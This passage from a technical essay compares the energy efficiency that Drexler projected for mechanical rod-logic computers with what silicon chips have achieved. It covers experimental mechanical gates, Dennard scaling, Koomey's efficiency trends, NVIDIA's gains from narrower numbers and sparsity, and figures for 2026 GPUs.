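| Power delivery | a motor that wastes half its input | 1 time |

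Memory need not use much energy, because a sensible design would not operate idle cells. Power delivery would raise energy use more than tenfold only if the motor wasted over 90 per cent of its input. The motor's size should not be a problem either. Drexler's list of capabilities, which Rintamaki reproduces, includes electromechanical conversion at more than 10^15 watts per cubic metre, so a motor for one processor would take up about a thousandth of the processor's volume.

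Communication is the most serious omission. Changing the voltage on one micrometre of ordinary chip wire uses nearly as much energy as the whole mechanical processor uses in a cycle. Mechanical signals avoid that energy use, but even at the speed of sound in diamond they would take a microsecond, or a thousand clock cycles, to cross a centimetre. A program that rarely uses distant data could keep most of the projected efficiency, but one that constantly exchanges data, as large AI models do, could easily lose a factor of ten or more. Input and output raise the same problem, because at some point the machine must convert motion into electric charge or light.

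### Mechanical gates that work

Experimenters have built mechanical logic gates, though with vibrating or bending parts instead of sliding rods. López-Suárez, Neri and Gammaitoni (2015), in *Sub k_B T micro-electromechanical irreversible logic gate*, made an OR gate from a silicon nitride cantilever, a flexible strip 200 micrometres long. The inputs were voltages on two nearby probes, and the output was the position of the strip's tip. Either voltage pulled the tip past the threshold for a 1. The researchers measured the heat over about 1,000 repetitions at each setting, and it fell well below kT when they switched the gate slowly enough.

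Many people had expected an OR gate to dissipate a minimum amount of heat because it does not preserve its inputs. But the experiment does not break the Landauer limit. The tip springs back when the voltages are removed, so the gate stores nothing, and the researchers note that keeping the result would require a memory that is subject to the limit. They also made a NOR gate by coupling a second cantilever to the first, and estimated a loss of 0.31 kT from the measured movements.

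Drexler claims that the losses in his gates approach zero as the motion slows. In the cantilever, slower operation reduced part of the loss, but the rest, caused by internal friction in the material, stayed constant. This constant part depends on the square of the distance moved, so a smaller gate could reduce it. The projected gate loss of 0.003 kT per interlock is still about a hundredth of what the researchers estimated for the NOR gate.

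Kish (2016) objected in *Comments on "sub-KBT micro-electromechanical irreversible logic gate"* that the measurement left out the energy needed to charge the input probes. He put the minimum at 70 to 100 kT per operation for any system in which thermal noise causes errors. The experiment probably used far more, since charging even one femtofarad to its 2.5 volts stores about 760,000 kT. A power supply could in principle recover this energy, but Kish argued that the switches needed to do so would waste as much energy as they recovered. His argument is weaker for rod logic, where one clock drive and flywheel serve many rods and no gate needs its own recovery switch.

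Romero and colleagues built a gate with mechanical inputs and outputs, so one gate can feed the next. Its moving part is a silicon nitride membrane 80 micrometres square and 80 nanometres thick, which vibrates at about 4 megahertz. A strong vibration represents 1 and a weak one 0. Input waves travel along the membrane and reinforce or cancel a steady pump wave. The group ran a NAND gate 6,000 times without an error, and another gate vibrated for two months without measurable wear. At its fastest, a gate took 10 milliseconds and used 23 femtojoules, which the group modelled from the measured motion. The group compares its gates' energy to that of a gate in a 1995 Pentium Pro. It calculates that a membrane 2 micrometres wide, under much less tension, could reach the Landauer limit at about 50,000 operations per second, and that graphene could allow gigahertz speeds.

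In *Programming nanomechanical computation with light*, Guo, Drost and colleagues (2026) worked much closer to the thermal floor. They used lasers to make a single silicon beam respond abruptly to its inputs and obtained all six standard logic gates from it. The vibration amplitude for a 1 was only about six times the thermal amplitude, which corresponds to a stored energy of about 18 kT. At the gate's natural top speed, thermal noise caused most of the errors, as the theory of error barriers predicts.

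The gate processed only about 40 bits per second, however, and a vibrating beam loses energy continuously. Its damping implies a loss of roughly 6,000 kT per bit. The lasers delivered several milliwatts, or around 10^16 kT per bit, and only about 1 per cent of the light entered the device. The experiment was not designed to save energy, but it illustrates how much more energy the equipment around a gate can use than the gate itself.

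| Gate | Moving part | Time per operation | Energy in the moving part |
|---|---|---|---|
| López-Suárez and colleagues, OR | 200 µm cantilever | up to about 60 ms | below 1 kT lost |
| Romero and colleagues, NAND | 80 µm membrane | 10 ms | 6 million kT used |
| Guo and colleagues, OR | silicon beam, 220 nm thick | 25 ms | 18 kT stored |
| Drexler's interlock (calculated) | 16 nm³ | 1 ns | 0.014 kT lost |

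Mechanical error correction has also begun to work. Jin, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Nanomechanical Error Correction*, stored one bit in three coupled drum-shaped resonators and struck one of them with short pulses of force. A pulse flipped a lone resonator 22 per cent of the time but the coupled system only 0.63 per cent, a 35-fold improvement, though the coupled system's true failure rate could be as high as 2.2 per cent. The method uses three resonators per bit, which is in line with the modest overhead estimated above for error correction.

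None of these devices has dry surfaces sliding past each other, so they don't test Drexler's drag figure. None of them is a computer, either. In 2019 *Turing complete mechanical processor via automated nonlinear system design* described most recent work on mechanical information processing as limited to trivial computations. Simulation has gone further than experiment. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews a study that used molecular dynamics to find the least energy needed to switch and reset a bit stored in a buckled graphene ribbon.

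### Mechanical logic as a rival to silicon

Engineers closer to the chip industry had more modest aims for mechanical logic than Drexler did. In 2007 Robert Blick's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed a computer made of "gates and pillars and levers and pistons" (Devitt 2007, *Wisconsin engineers ready a blueprint for a nanomechanical computer*). Its basic element was a transistor in which a tiny moving pillar controls an electric current. *Nanomechanical computers*, a commentary on the news, points out that this principle is rather different from rod logic.

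According to Nanowerk's *Nanomechanical computers* (2007), the group expected its machine to use orders of magnitude less power than CMOS and to work at up to 500°C. But the elements ran at about 1 gigahertz, too slow to compete where speed mattered, so the group intended the machine for cars, toys, household appliances and spacecraft. The group had shown only that single elements worked. The semiconductor industry's joint forecast, *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011), still assessed a nanoelectromechanical device, which combines moving parts with electric charge, alongside atomic switches and several spin-based devices. Both sources concern electromechanical switches, so neither supports or refutes the figures for rod logic.

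### How uncertain the figures are

No error range on rod logic's projected performance can account for the possibility that no one can build it. *Nanotechnology* (1995), a notebook last updated in July 2026, records that molecular technology has not developed along Drexler's lines and that even people he inspired turned to wetter, more chemical methods. Kakama, in *Open notebook*, sketches an experimental route to rod logic but lists a demonstration gate among the remaining steps.

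If the machine could be built, its published energy of 6 × 10^-17 joules per cycle would be close to the best case for that architecture, since half of it goes to erasing the registers. A thousandfold increase in drag gives a worst case of 3 × 10^-14 joules per cycle, and applying Kish's minimum of 70 to 100 kT to every rod gives a similar figure of 3 to 4 × 10^-14. In the worst case, the processor would perform about 3 × 10^13 instructions per joule instead of 1.7 × 10^16, and each interlock would lose up to 10 kT instead of 0.014 kT.

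The published figure for energy loss is more likely to be too low than too high, because the criticisms of the drag calculation all imply a larger loss and the design has to recover over 99 per cent of its kinetic energy. A more cautious estimate for the processor alone is a loss 50 to 100 times larger, which gives roughly 2 to 3 × 10^14 instructions per joule. Heavy communication could reduce that efficiency by another factor of ten or more.

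The volume and mass figures depend less on friction. Doubling every dimension to reduce errors and giving each processor a megabyte of register memory could together cut the projected computing per unit volume by up to about a hundredfold, before any allowance for cooling.

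## How silicon cut the energy of an operation

Most of the energy a CMOS chip uses goes into charging and discharging its wires and transistors. To raise a wire of capacitance C to the supply voltage V, the power supply delivers a charge of CV at voltage V, which takes CV² of energy. Half of this energy is stored on the wire, and the other half turns into heat in the transistor that the charge flows through, whatever the transistor's resistance. When the wire drains to ground, the stored half becomes heat too, so each change of voltage dissipates ½CV².

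Smaller parts, a lower voltage and fewer switching wires per useful result all save energy. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage saves as much as cutting the capacitance to a quarter.

### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that when a transistor's dimensions and supply voltage shrink by the same factor, the electric field inside it stays the same, so the transistor still works but runs faster and uses less energy.

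Suppose a new generation of chips shrinks every dimension to 0.7 of its former size. A transistor's control electrode, called the gate, forms a capacitor with the silicon beneath it. The capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulator between the gate and the silicon. The area falls to 0.49 and the thickness to 0.7, so the capacitance falls to 0.7. If the voltage also falls to 0.7, the energy of each switching event, which is proportional to CV², falls to 0.7 × 0.49, or about a third of what it was.

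The smaller transistor also switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. The power per transistor halves, and twice as many transistors fit in the same area. A chip of the same size then does 2.9 times as much work without giving off more heat. With a new generation every two years, operations per joule would double about every 1.3 years.

Real voltages fell less regularly than this. Most chips ran on 5 volts until about 1990 and on little more than 1 volt by the mid-2000s. That drop alone, without any reduction in capacitance, cut CV² by a factor of about 20. In the two decades since, voltages have fallen to roughly 0.7 volts, which has cut CV² by only another factor of two or three.

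### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Designers who lower the supply voltage have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor will pass too little current and switch slowly. But a transistor below its threshold still leaks, because thermal motion carries some electrons over the barrier. At room temperature, even in an ideal transistor, each 60-millivolt drop in the threshold multiplies the leakage current by about ten, so a drop of 0.3 volts multiplies it by about 100,000. The 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature and not on size, so shrinking the transistor does not help.

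Figures collected by Ho and colleagues show that leakage grew as chip features shrank. At 1 micrometre, leakage used about 0.01 per cent as much power as switching did. At 100 nanometres, in the early 2000s, it used about 10 per cent as much, and the industry projected that it would overtake switching by the end of the decade. Chip makers avoided that largely by keeping the voltage near 1 volt.

If a transistor's dimensions shrink to 0.7 of their previous size but its voltage stays fixed, the energy of a switching event falls to 0.7 of its previous value, instead of the 0.34 it would reach if the voltage shrank in proportion. If the clock still ran 1.4 times faster and the chip still held twice as many transistors, the chip would give off twice the heat. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds. In *Computing's Energy Problem*, Horowitz (2014) concluded that power had replaced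 the number of transistors as the main limit on performance.

The FinFET, a later transistor design, solved most of the leakage problem by wrapping the gate around a thin fin of silicon, so that the gate controls the current more tightly. Ho and colleagues cite about 10 nanoamperes of leakage for an older transistor. At that rate, the 80 billion transistors of an H100 would waste 520 watts, three-quarters of the chip's power rating. With the least leaky FinFETs they cite, the total would be about 0.01 watts, though fast chips use leakier versions. FinFETs did not restart the steady fall in voltage, because the 60-millivolt rule applies to them too.

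A designer can still run a chip at a lower voltage, but as Horowitz notes in a set of seminar slides, this saves energy only by giving up speed. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, describes an experimental NVIDIA chip that runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts, with clock rates from 152 to 1,760 megahertz. By the CV² formula, an operation at the lowest voltage should take about a fifth of the energy it takes at the highest, but the clock runs nearly twelve times slower. More processors can make up for the lost speed, which is one reason chips since the mid-2000s have had many cores instead of one fast one.

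### The measured record

ENIAC, the American vacuum-tube computer of 1946, drew 174 kilowatts to perform 5,000 additions per second, or about 35 joules per addition. In Electronic Design in 2016, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chip maker AMD estimated that the energy efficiency of computers at full output rose by a factor of more than ten billion between the mid-1940s and 2000.

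Koomey (2015), in *Our article, "Efficiency's brief reprieve"*, estimates that the energy efficiency of computing doubled about every 1.5 years in the half-century before 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey (2016) gives 1.6 and 2.6 years and attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, which he dates to around 2000, a few years before voltages levelled off completely. Over a decade, efficiency grows by a factor of 100 if it doubles every 1.5 years, but by a factor of only 13 if it doubles every 2.7 years.

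Chips for AI have improved somewhat faster. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the efficiency of the leading chips has doubled about every two years. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues measured whole installations, including cooling and power conversion, and found that energy efficiency for 16-bit operations rose 34 per cent a year between 2019 and 2025. Nearly all of the gain came from better chips, because cooling and power conversion already wasted little energy.

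Some of the efficiency gain in AI chips comes from using numbers with fewer bits and circuits built for matrix operations. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that energy efficiency doubled every 3.0 years across 43 AI chips, slightly slower than Koomey's rate for computers in general.

| What improved | Period | Doubling time (years) | Gain per decade |
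|---|---|---|---|
| Computers at full output | 1946–2000 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Computers at full output | after 2000 | 2.7 | 13 |
| AI chips, 32-bit arithmetic | 2010–2023 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Leading AI chips | to 2024 | 2 | 30 |
| AI supercomputers, 16-bit arithmetic | 2019–2025 | 2.4 | 19 |

Koomey and Naffziger also tracked efficiency in typical use, which doubled every 1.7 years for AMD's notebook computers between 2008 and 2016. A notebook works at full output only 1 or 2 per cent of the time, so its maker can save a lot of energy by designing it to switch off idle parts. That lengthens battery life but doesn't reduce the energy of an operation.

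### Doing more with each instruction

Once smaller transistors brought less benefit, designers looked for savings in the energy that chips spent on work other than arithmetic, most of which went to handling instructions. Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, cites measurements showing that a small ARM processor spent about 250 picojoules on each instruction. Adding two 16-bit numbers takes only 0.032 picojoules, so almost 99.99 per cent of the energy went to overhead. Much of that overhead came from guessing which instructions would come next and reordering them to save time.

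A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip NVIDIA makes, does no such guessing. It also puts many arithmetic units under one control unit, so one instruction makes them all perform the same step on different numbers. Dally estimates that in a 45-nanometre process, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs still takes about 30 picojoules for each multiply-add, compared with 1.5 picojoules for the multiply-add itself.

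NVIDIA's solution was to make each instruction do more. In 2017 it introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add the result to a third in a single instruction. This takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, so the fixed 30 picojoules covers 128 operations instead of two.

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
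| Multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 16 |
| Four multiply-adds | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 |

The matrix instruction therefore cuts the energy per operation by a factor of 14 with no change to the transistors. In a talk published as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally puts the overhead in NVIDIA's current chips at about 11 per cent, so reducing it further can save little more. Programs that cannot arrange their work as matrix multiplications still incur most of the old overhead. Ho and colleagues describe the same trade-off in the progression from general-purpose processors to GPUs to Google's more specialised AI chips, where each step shares control circuitry among more arithmetic units but suits fewer kinds of program.

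### Narrower numbers

Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so designers could also use fewer bits per number. NVIDIA's 2012 chips used 32-bit numbers for neural networks because the company had designed them for graphics and scientific computing. Later generations added 16-bit, 8-bit and finally 4-bit formats. By the square rule, halving the number of bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. The Next Platform reports that Dally gives a factor of 16 for the step from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit whole numbers. He claims a factor of 32 for the full reduction from 32 bits to 4, half of what the square rule predicts.

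A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so extra techniques are needed to make it accurate enough. NVIDIA's format attaches an 8-bit scale factor to every group of 16 numbers, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. The software also chooses a scale that cuts off a few extreme values, which leaves finer steps for the many values near zero. Dally says a well-chosen cut-off makes 4 bits nearly as accurate as 6.

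Another saving comes from skipping multiplications by zero. A network's designers can set two of every four weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero, then train it further to recover the lost accuracy. A chip that stores only the two remaining weights and their positions does half the multiplications. This is called structured sparsity, and chip makers usually count the skipped multiplications in their advertised speeds.

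### The thousandfold gain

In 2023 Dally combined these sources to explain a thousandfold improvement in NVIDIA's chips over a decade, sometimes called Huang's law after the company's chief executive. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023) reports that better manufacturing contributed only a factor of 2.5. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the account to the B200, a newer chip made of two large pieces of silicon joined together.

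| Source of the gain | Factor, 2012–2023 | Factor, 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower numbers | 16 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Structured sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Both totals measure speed, in operations per second per chip. Dally separately reports a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency over the twelve years to 2024, during which speed rose 5,000-fold, so the newest chip must draw about four times as much power as the oldest. Even without the second piece of silicon, which adds speed but saves no energy, the factors in the table multiply to 2,400, about twice the efficiency gain that Dally reports.

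Much of the factor of 1,250 comes from a change in what counts as an operation. The 2012 figure is for 32-bit arithmetic, and the 2024 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Dividing by 32 for the narrower numbers and by 2 for the skipped multiplications leaves a factor of about 20 in twelve years, or a doubling every 2.8 years. The correction is rough because Dally's factors of 32 and 2 describe speed rather than energy, but the result agrees well with Koomey's rate since 2000 and with Epoch AI's rate for 32-bit arithmetic.

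The user of a neural network benefits from the full factor of 1,250, provided the network still works with 4-bit numbers and half its weights removed. A comparison with rod logic has to be stricter, because narrower numbers and matrix instructions reduce the number of gates that switch for each result, and a mechanical computer could also use both. Of the factors in the table, only the factor of 3 from manufacturing lowers the energy of a single gate operation. Dally estimated it from performance per watt. It is small partly because the names of manufacturing processes overstate their progress. The wire spacing shrank slightly less than threefold between "28 nanometres" and "4 nanometres", although the names differ by a factor of seven.

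### Where the energy goes now

Ho and colleagues compiled typical energy figures for modern processors, which the table below also gives in multiples of kT. DRAM is the main memory, which is on separate chips from the processor.

| Event | Energy (femtojoules) | Multiple of kT |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one CMOS gate | 0.1 to 100 | 24,000 to 24 million |
| One FP16 operation | 150 | 36 million |
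| Moving one bit across a chip | 600 | 145 million |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5,000 | 1.2 billion |

The upper end of the range for a gate must refer to older gates or ones that drive long wires. An FP16 multiplication that uses 150 femtojoules involves about 100 gate operations even in a bare circuit, so each operation can use only about 1.5 femtojoules.

The last two rows are for a single bit. Moving a 16-bit number across the chip takes 9.6 picojoules, as much as 64 FP16 operations, and reading it from DRAM takes about eight times as much. Nearly all of this energy goes to moving data over a distance. By Dally's figures for a 45-nanometre process, reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit, 50 from a large memory spread across the chip and 640 from DRAM. The large memory consists of many small ones, so 45 of its 50 picojoules go to sending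 the address out and bringing the data back. Even in the smallest memory, the cell that holds the bit uses negligible energy.

With narrower numbers, moving data takes a larger share of the energy, because halving a number's width halves the energy needed to move it but cuts the multiplication energy to a quarter.

Engineers disagree about whether computing or moving data uses more energy in practice. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Efficiency Through Technology Advancement* (2025), Vivienne Sze of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that moving data uses much more energy than computing in AI systems. Dally said at the same workshop that most of the energy now goes to computation because communication has become more efficient. In his own breakdown of an experimental AI chip, the arithmetic circuits use 47 per cent of the energy, and on-chip memory and data movement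 use the rest. Both views can be right for different work. Dally's team designed the chip to reuse each number many times once it had arrived, which a chip writing text for a single user cannot do.

Wires also dominate energy use inside the arithmetic circuits, because their capacitance per micrometre has not fallen as transistors shrank. This capacitance depends on the ratio of a wire's height to its distance from neighbouring wires, which stays the same when all dimensions shrink together. The total length of wire has grown to kilometres per chip because there are more transistors to connect. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study that already attributed about half of all switching energy to wires.

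The H100 is rated at 700 watts and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second, so it uses 3.8 × 10^-7 joules per cycle. If a tenth of its 80 billion transistors switch in each cycle, that comes to 4.8 × 10^-17 joules per switching transistor, almost exactly the loss in one micrometre of wire. The transistors are only about 0.1 micrometres apart, so the chip would use all its rated power if each switching transistor drove a wire just long enough to pass ten others.

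### A forecast made in 2000

In January 2000, two Hewlett-Packard scientists reviewing the prospects for silicon reported that the American semiconductor industry was aiming for chips 256 times as capable by 2012 with no increase in power. That goal required eight doublings in twelve years, or one every 1.5 years, the rate Koomey found for the previous half-century. At the slower rate that followed, efficiency rose only about 22-fold in those twelve years, and general-purpose chips would have taken until about 2022 to reach the goal.

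The scientists' estimate of the upper limit of silicon's efficiency was much too low. They calculated that an ideal computer that erases bits could add two ten-digit numbers with about 100 bit operations, and so perform 3 × 10^16 additions per joule. They wrote that this was around a billion times the upper limit for silicon in 2010, which would put that limit at about 3 × 10^7 additions per joule. A one-gigahertz processor that draws 30 watts and completes one addition per cycle reaches that figure, and such processors were on sale in 2000. Projecting Epoch AI's 32-bit trend backwards from the best chip of 2022 gives about 2 × 10^10 operations per joule in 2010, more than 600 times the scientists' limit.

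They also warned that if transistors kept shrinking at the same pace, the charge needed to switch one would fall from about 1,000 electrons to eight by 2010 and to less than one by 2020. The shrinking slowed before that happened. In any case, most of the charge in a modern chip is on the wires, and charging one micrometre of wire to 0.7 volts still takes nearly 900 electrons.

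## Energy per operation, projected and achieved

In 1992, the year *Nanosystems* appeared, a common desktop processor such as Intel's 486 ran about 50 million instructions per second on about 5 watts, or 10^7 instructions per joule. Drexler projected that his benchmark mechanical processor would perform 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per joule, which is 1.7 billion times as many, or 9.2 orders of magnitude more. Silicon has since achieved between a quarter and two-thirds of those orders of magnitude, depending on what counts as an operation.

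### The efficiency of current chips

Chip makers often advertise speeds that include multiplications the chip skips. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 1.979 × 10^15 FP16 operations per second, which assumes structured sparsity. The dense speed, at which the chip carries out every multiplication, is half that. Epoch AI lists it as 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.4 × 10^12 per joule.

NVIDIA also advertises two speeds for Rubin, the GPU it began shipping in 2026: 50 petaFLOPS (50 × 10^15 operations per second) for running FP4 models and 35 petaFLOPS for training them. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin* that the higher figure relies on circuitry that finds zeros in the data as they arrive and skips them. Unlike structured sparsity, which programmers mostly ignored because it can make a model less accurate, the new method doesn't change the numbers. But the chip approaches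 50 petaFLOPS only if the data happen to contain enough zeros, and many engineers doubt that they will.

The dense figure follows from the hardware. Rubin has 224 processing blocks that can each complete 32,768 4-bit multiply-adds per cycle, and it runs at 2.38 billion cycles per second. Counting each multiply-add as two operations gives 35 petaFLOPS.

Rubin's power is adjustable, with default settings of 1,800 and 2,300 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* links the increase from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to higher clock speeds, so the 35 petaFLOPS probably requires the higher setting. At 2,300 watts, that is 1.5 × 10^13 FP4 operations per joule. The lower setting is more efficient because the chip loses proportionally less speed than power, but even with no loss of speed it would reach only 1.9 × 10^13.

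At FP16, Rubin performs 1.7 × 10^12 operations per joule at maximum power, about 20 per cent more than the H100 did four years earlier. Its speed, 4 petaFLOPS, is about four times the H100's, but its maximum power is more than three times as high. NVIDIA doubled the width of the matrix circuits for FP4 and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones, because it expects AI work to move to the narrower formats. Compared with Blackwell, the generation between the two, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast at FP16 and its maximum power is 1.6 to 2.3 times as high. FP16 operations per joule may therefore have fallen since Blackwell, unless Rubin draws less than its maximum power on 16-bit work.

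The main rival to Rubin is the MI455X, which AMD released in July 2026. AMD lists 40.3 petaFLOPS at FP4 and 5 petaFLOPS at dense FP16, or 10.1 with structured sparsity. The chip's power draw is less certain, but AlgeriaTech, a small news site, reports more than 2 kilowatts for one chip and nearly 245 kilowatts for a full rack. According to AMD, a rack holds 72 of the chips and performs 2.9 × 10^18 FP4 operations per second. The efficiency is therefore about the same as Rubin's, between 1.2 × 10^13 FP4 operations per joule for the whole rack, including its ordinary processors and network equipment, and 2.0 × 10^13 for a chip that draws exactly 2 kilowatts.

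General-purpose processors (CPUs) are far less efficient. NVIDIA's Vera, the CPU that accompanies Rubin, has 88 cores. If each core completed three instructions per cycle at 3 billion cycles per second, and the chip drew 400 watts, Vera would perform 2 × 10^9 instructions per joule. The speed and power are round assumptions for a large server processor. Dally's figure of 250 picojoules per instruction for a small ARM processor implies 4 × 10^9 instructions per joule, which is of the same order.

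| Machine | Operation | Operations per second | Power | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop processor, 1992 | instruction | 5 × 10^7 | 5 W | 10^7 |
| Drexler's benchmark, 1992 (calculated) | instruction | 10^9 | 60 nW | 1.7 × 10^16 |
| Server CPU, 2026 (estimated) | instruction | 8 × 10^11 | 400 W | 2 × 10^9 |
| H100, 2022 | dense FP16 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 700 W | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Rubin, 2026 | dense FP16 | 4.0 × 10^15 | 2,300 W | 1.7 × 10^12 |
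| MI455X, 2026 | dense FP16 | 5.0 × 10^15 | over 2,000 W | 1.5 to 2.5 × 10^12 |
| Rubin, 2026 | dense FP4 | 3.5 × 10^16 | 2,300 W | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| MI455X, 2026 | dense FP4 | 4.0 × 10^16 | over 2,000 W | 1.2 to 2.0 × 10^13 |

### The share of the projected gain

Efficiency has grown by repeated multiplication, so it makes sense to count each tenfold improvement equally. On that basis, the share of the projected gain that silicon has captured is

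share = log(now ÷ 1992) ÷ log(projected ÷ 1992).

For Rubin at FP4, efficiency has risen by a factor of 1.5 million since 1992. That is 6.2 orders of magnitude, or 67 per cent of the projected 9.2.

| Operation | Orders of magnitude gained since 1992 | Share of the projected 9.2 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, Rubin | 6.2 | 67% | 1,100 |
| FP16, Rubin | 5.2 | 57% | 10,000 |
| FP16, H100 | 5.1 | 56% | 12,000 |
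| Instruction, server CPU | 2.3 | 25% | 8 million |

The shares for AI chips do not depend much on the starting point. If the 1992 processor had been three times better or worse than 10^7 instructions per joule, Rubin's share at FP4 would still lie between 65 and 69 per cent. Using a sparse speed instead of a dense one at most doubles a chip's efficiency figure, which adds about 3 percentage points to its share.

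The CPU's share is less certain, because a modern instruction often does more work than one from 1992, and some now perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Koomey's doubling times, which apply to the computing work of whole computers, imply a gain of about 30,000 times between 1992 and 2026, or 4.5 orders of magnitude. That would be almost half of the projected orders of magnitude instead of a quarter.

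A logarithmic share can also mislead about how much improvement is left. Rubin's 67 per cent still leaves a factor of 1,100, so it has reached only 0.09 per cent of the projected efficiency. That factor matters to someone who has a fixed supply of power and wants as much computing as possible, but much less to someone with a fixed amount of computing to do. A job that used 100 joules in 1992 would use 0.00007 joules if Rubin could do it in the same number of FP4 operations, so nearly all the possible saving in electricity has already happened.

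### Why the gap is larger for a single gate

The gap between silicon and the mechanical design is about a thousand times larger per gate operation than per FP4 operation. Rubin has 336 billion transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, each switching transistor uses 2.9 × 10^-17 joules at 2,300 watts, compared with 4.8 × 10^-17 joules for the H100. A simple CMOS gate usually switches its transistors in pairs, so a gate operation on Rubin takes about 6 × 10^-17 joules, or 14,000 kT.

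One gate in Rubin uses almost exactly as much energy as Drexler projected for a full cycle of his whole processor, which has a million interlocks. The gate therefore uses about a million times as much energy as one interlock, if the interlock's figure includes a share of the registers' losses. If the figure includes only the losses in the mechanical gates themselves, the ratio is between four and five million.

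The gap is much smaller for an FP4 operation because the two machines switch very different numbers of gates to produce one result. The mechanical processor drives all its interlocks every cycle, so each instruction uses a million interlock operations, even if it only adds two small numbers. Rubin shares its control circuitry among millions of small multiplications, and each FP4 operation uses only as much energy as about 1,100 gate operations.

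| Machine and result | Gate operations per result | Joules per gate operation | Joules per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical benchmark, one instruction | 1,000,000 | 6 × 10^-23 | 6 × 10^-17 |
| Rubin, one FP4 operation | 1,100 | 6 × 10^-17 | 6.6 × 10^-14 |
| Rubin, one FP16 operation | 10,000 | 6 × 10^-17 | 5.8 × 10^-13 |
| Server CPU, one instruction | 8,000,000 | 6 × 10^-17 | 5 × 10^-10 |

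Rubin's gates use a million times as much energy as the interlocks, but Rubin needs about 900 times fewer of them per result, so it uses about 1,100 times as much energy per result. By contrast, an instruction on the CPU uses as much energy as about 8 million gate operations, so the gap per instruction is wider than the gap per gate. This figure assumes that the CPU's gates use as much energy as Rubin's, which is reasonable because NVIDIA makes both chips' computing circuits on 3-nanometre processes.

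A modern CPU uses much of its energy to run faster. Vera has 227 billion transistors, or about 2.6 billion per core, and uses many of them to store data nearby and predict which instructions will come next. The mechanical benchmark has none of this, and neither did the 486, which had about 1.2 million transistors. A closer match would be a simple silicon processor with a million of today's gates. If a tenth of them switched in each cycle and each cycle completed one instruction, it would perform 1.7 × 10^11 instructions per joule. It would run a single program much more slowly than one of Vera's cores, but its efficiency gain since 1992 would be 4.2 orders of magnitude, or 46 per cent of the projection. The mechanical design would still be 100,000 times as efficient.

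The share can also be calculated for gates alone. The best gates that Frank and Knight described in 1997 had a capacitance of about 30 femtofarads, so at the 5 volts of an early-1990s chip, such a gate would use 3.8 × 10^-13 joules each time it switched. The projected interlock would improve on that by 9.8 orders of magnitude. Rubin's gate improves on it by 3.8 orders, or 39 per cent of the projected 9.8. If the starting point is the same gate at 1 volt, the most efficient case in 1997, the share falls to 29 per cent, because lower voltages had already brought part of the gain.

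### Does faster AI arithmetic count?

Silicon has achieved two-thirds of the projected gain if the estimate includes its use of fewer gates per result, and a little over a third otherwise.

There is a case for measuring efficiency by the energy needed to complete a task, such as translating a document or training a model, because users care about that more than the energy per gate operation. By that measure, AI users have already received most of the orders of magnitude of improvement in efficiency that Drexler projected for computing in general.

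But a mechanical computer could use the same techniques. Rubin has about 23,000 transistors for each FP4 operation it completes per cycle. A mechanical copy would have one interlock for each transistor and drive all of them in every cycle. At 6 × 10^-23 joules per interlock, it would use 1.4 × 10^-18 joules per FP4 operation, or perform about 7 × 10^17 operations per joule. That is nearly 50,000 times Rubin's efficiency, instead of 1,100 times. Measured against this copy, Rubin's share of the gain falls from 67 to 57 per cent.

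Even 57 per cent is generous, because the calculation still starts from a 1992 processor that used a whole instruction for each small multiplication. Engineers in 1992 could have built a chip for 4-bit matrix arithmetic that was far more efficient at that task than a 486. If all three machines use the same architecture, they differ only in energy per gate. The gate-level share of 29 to 39 per cent is therefore the better measure for judging Drexler's claim about the technology, while the 67 per cent better measures the change in the energy needed to run AI.

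The shares for AI chips also assume that the chips run at peak speed. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured only 7 to 21 billion operations per joule on a B300 running a small language model. That is a gain of 2.8 to 3.3 orders of magnitude over 1992, or 31 to 36 per cent of the projection, which is not much better than a CPU's share. However, the workload suited the chip badly.

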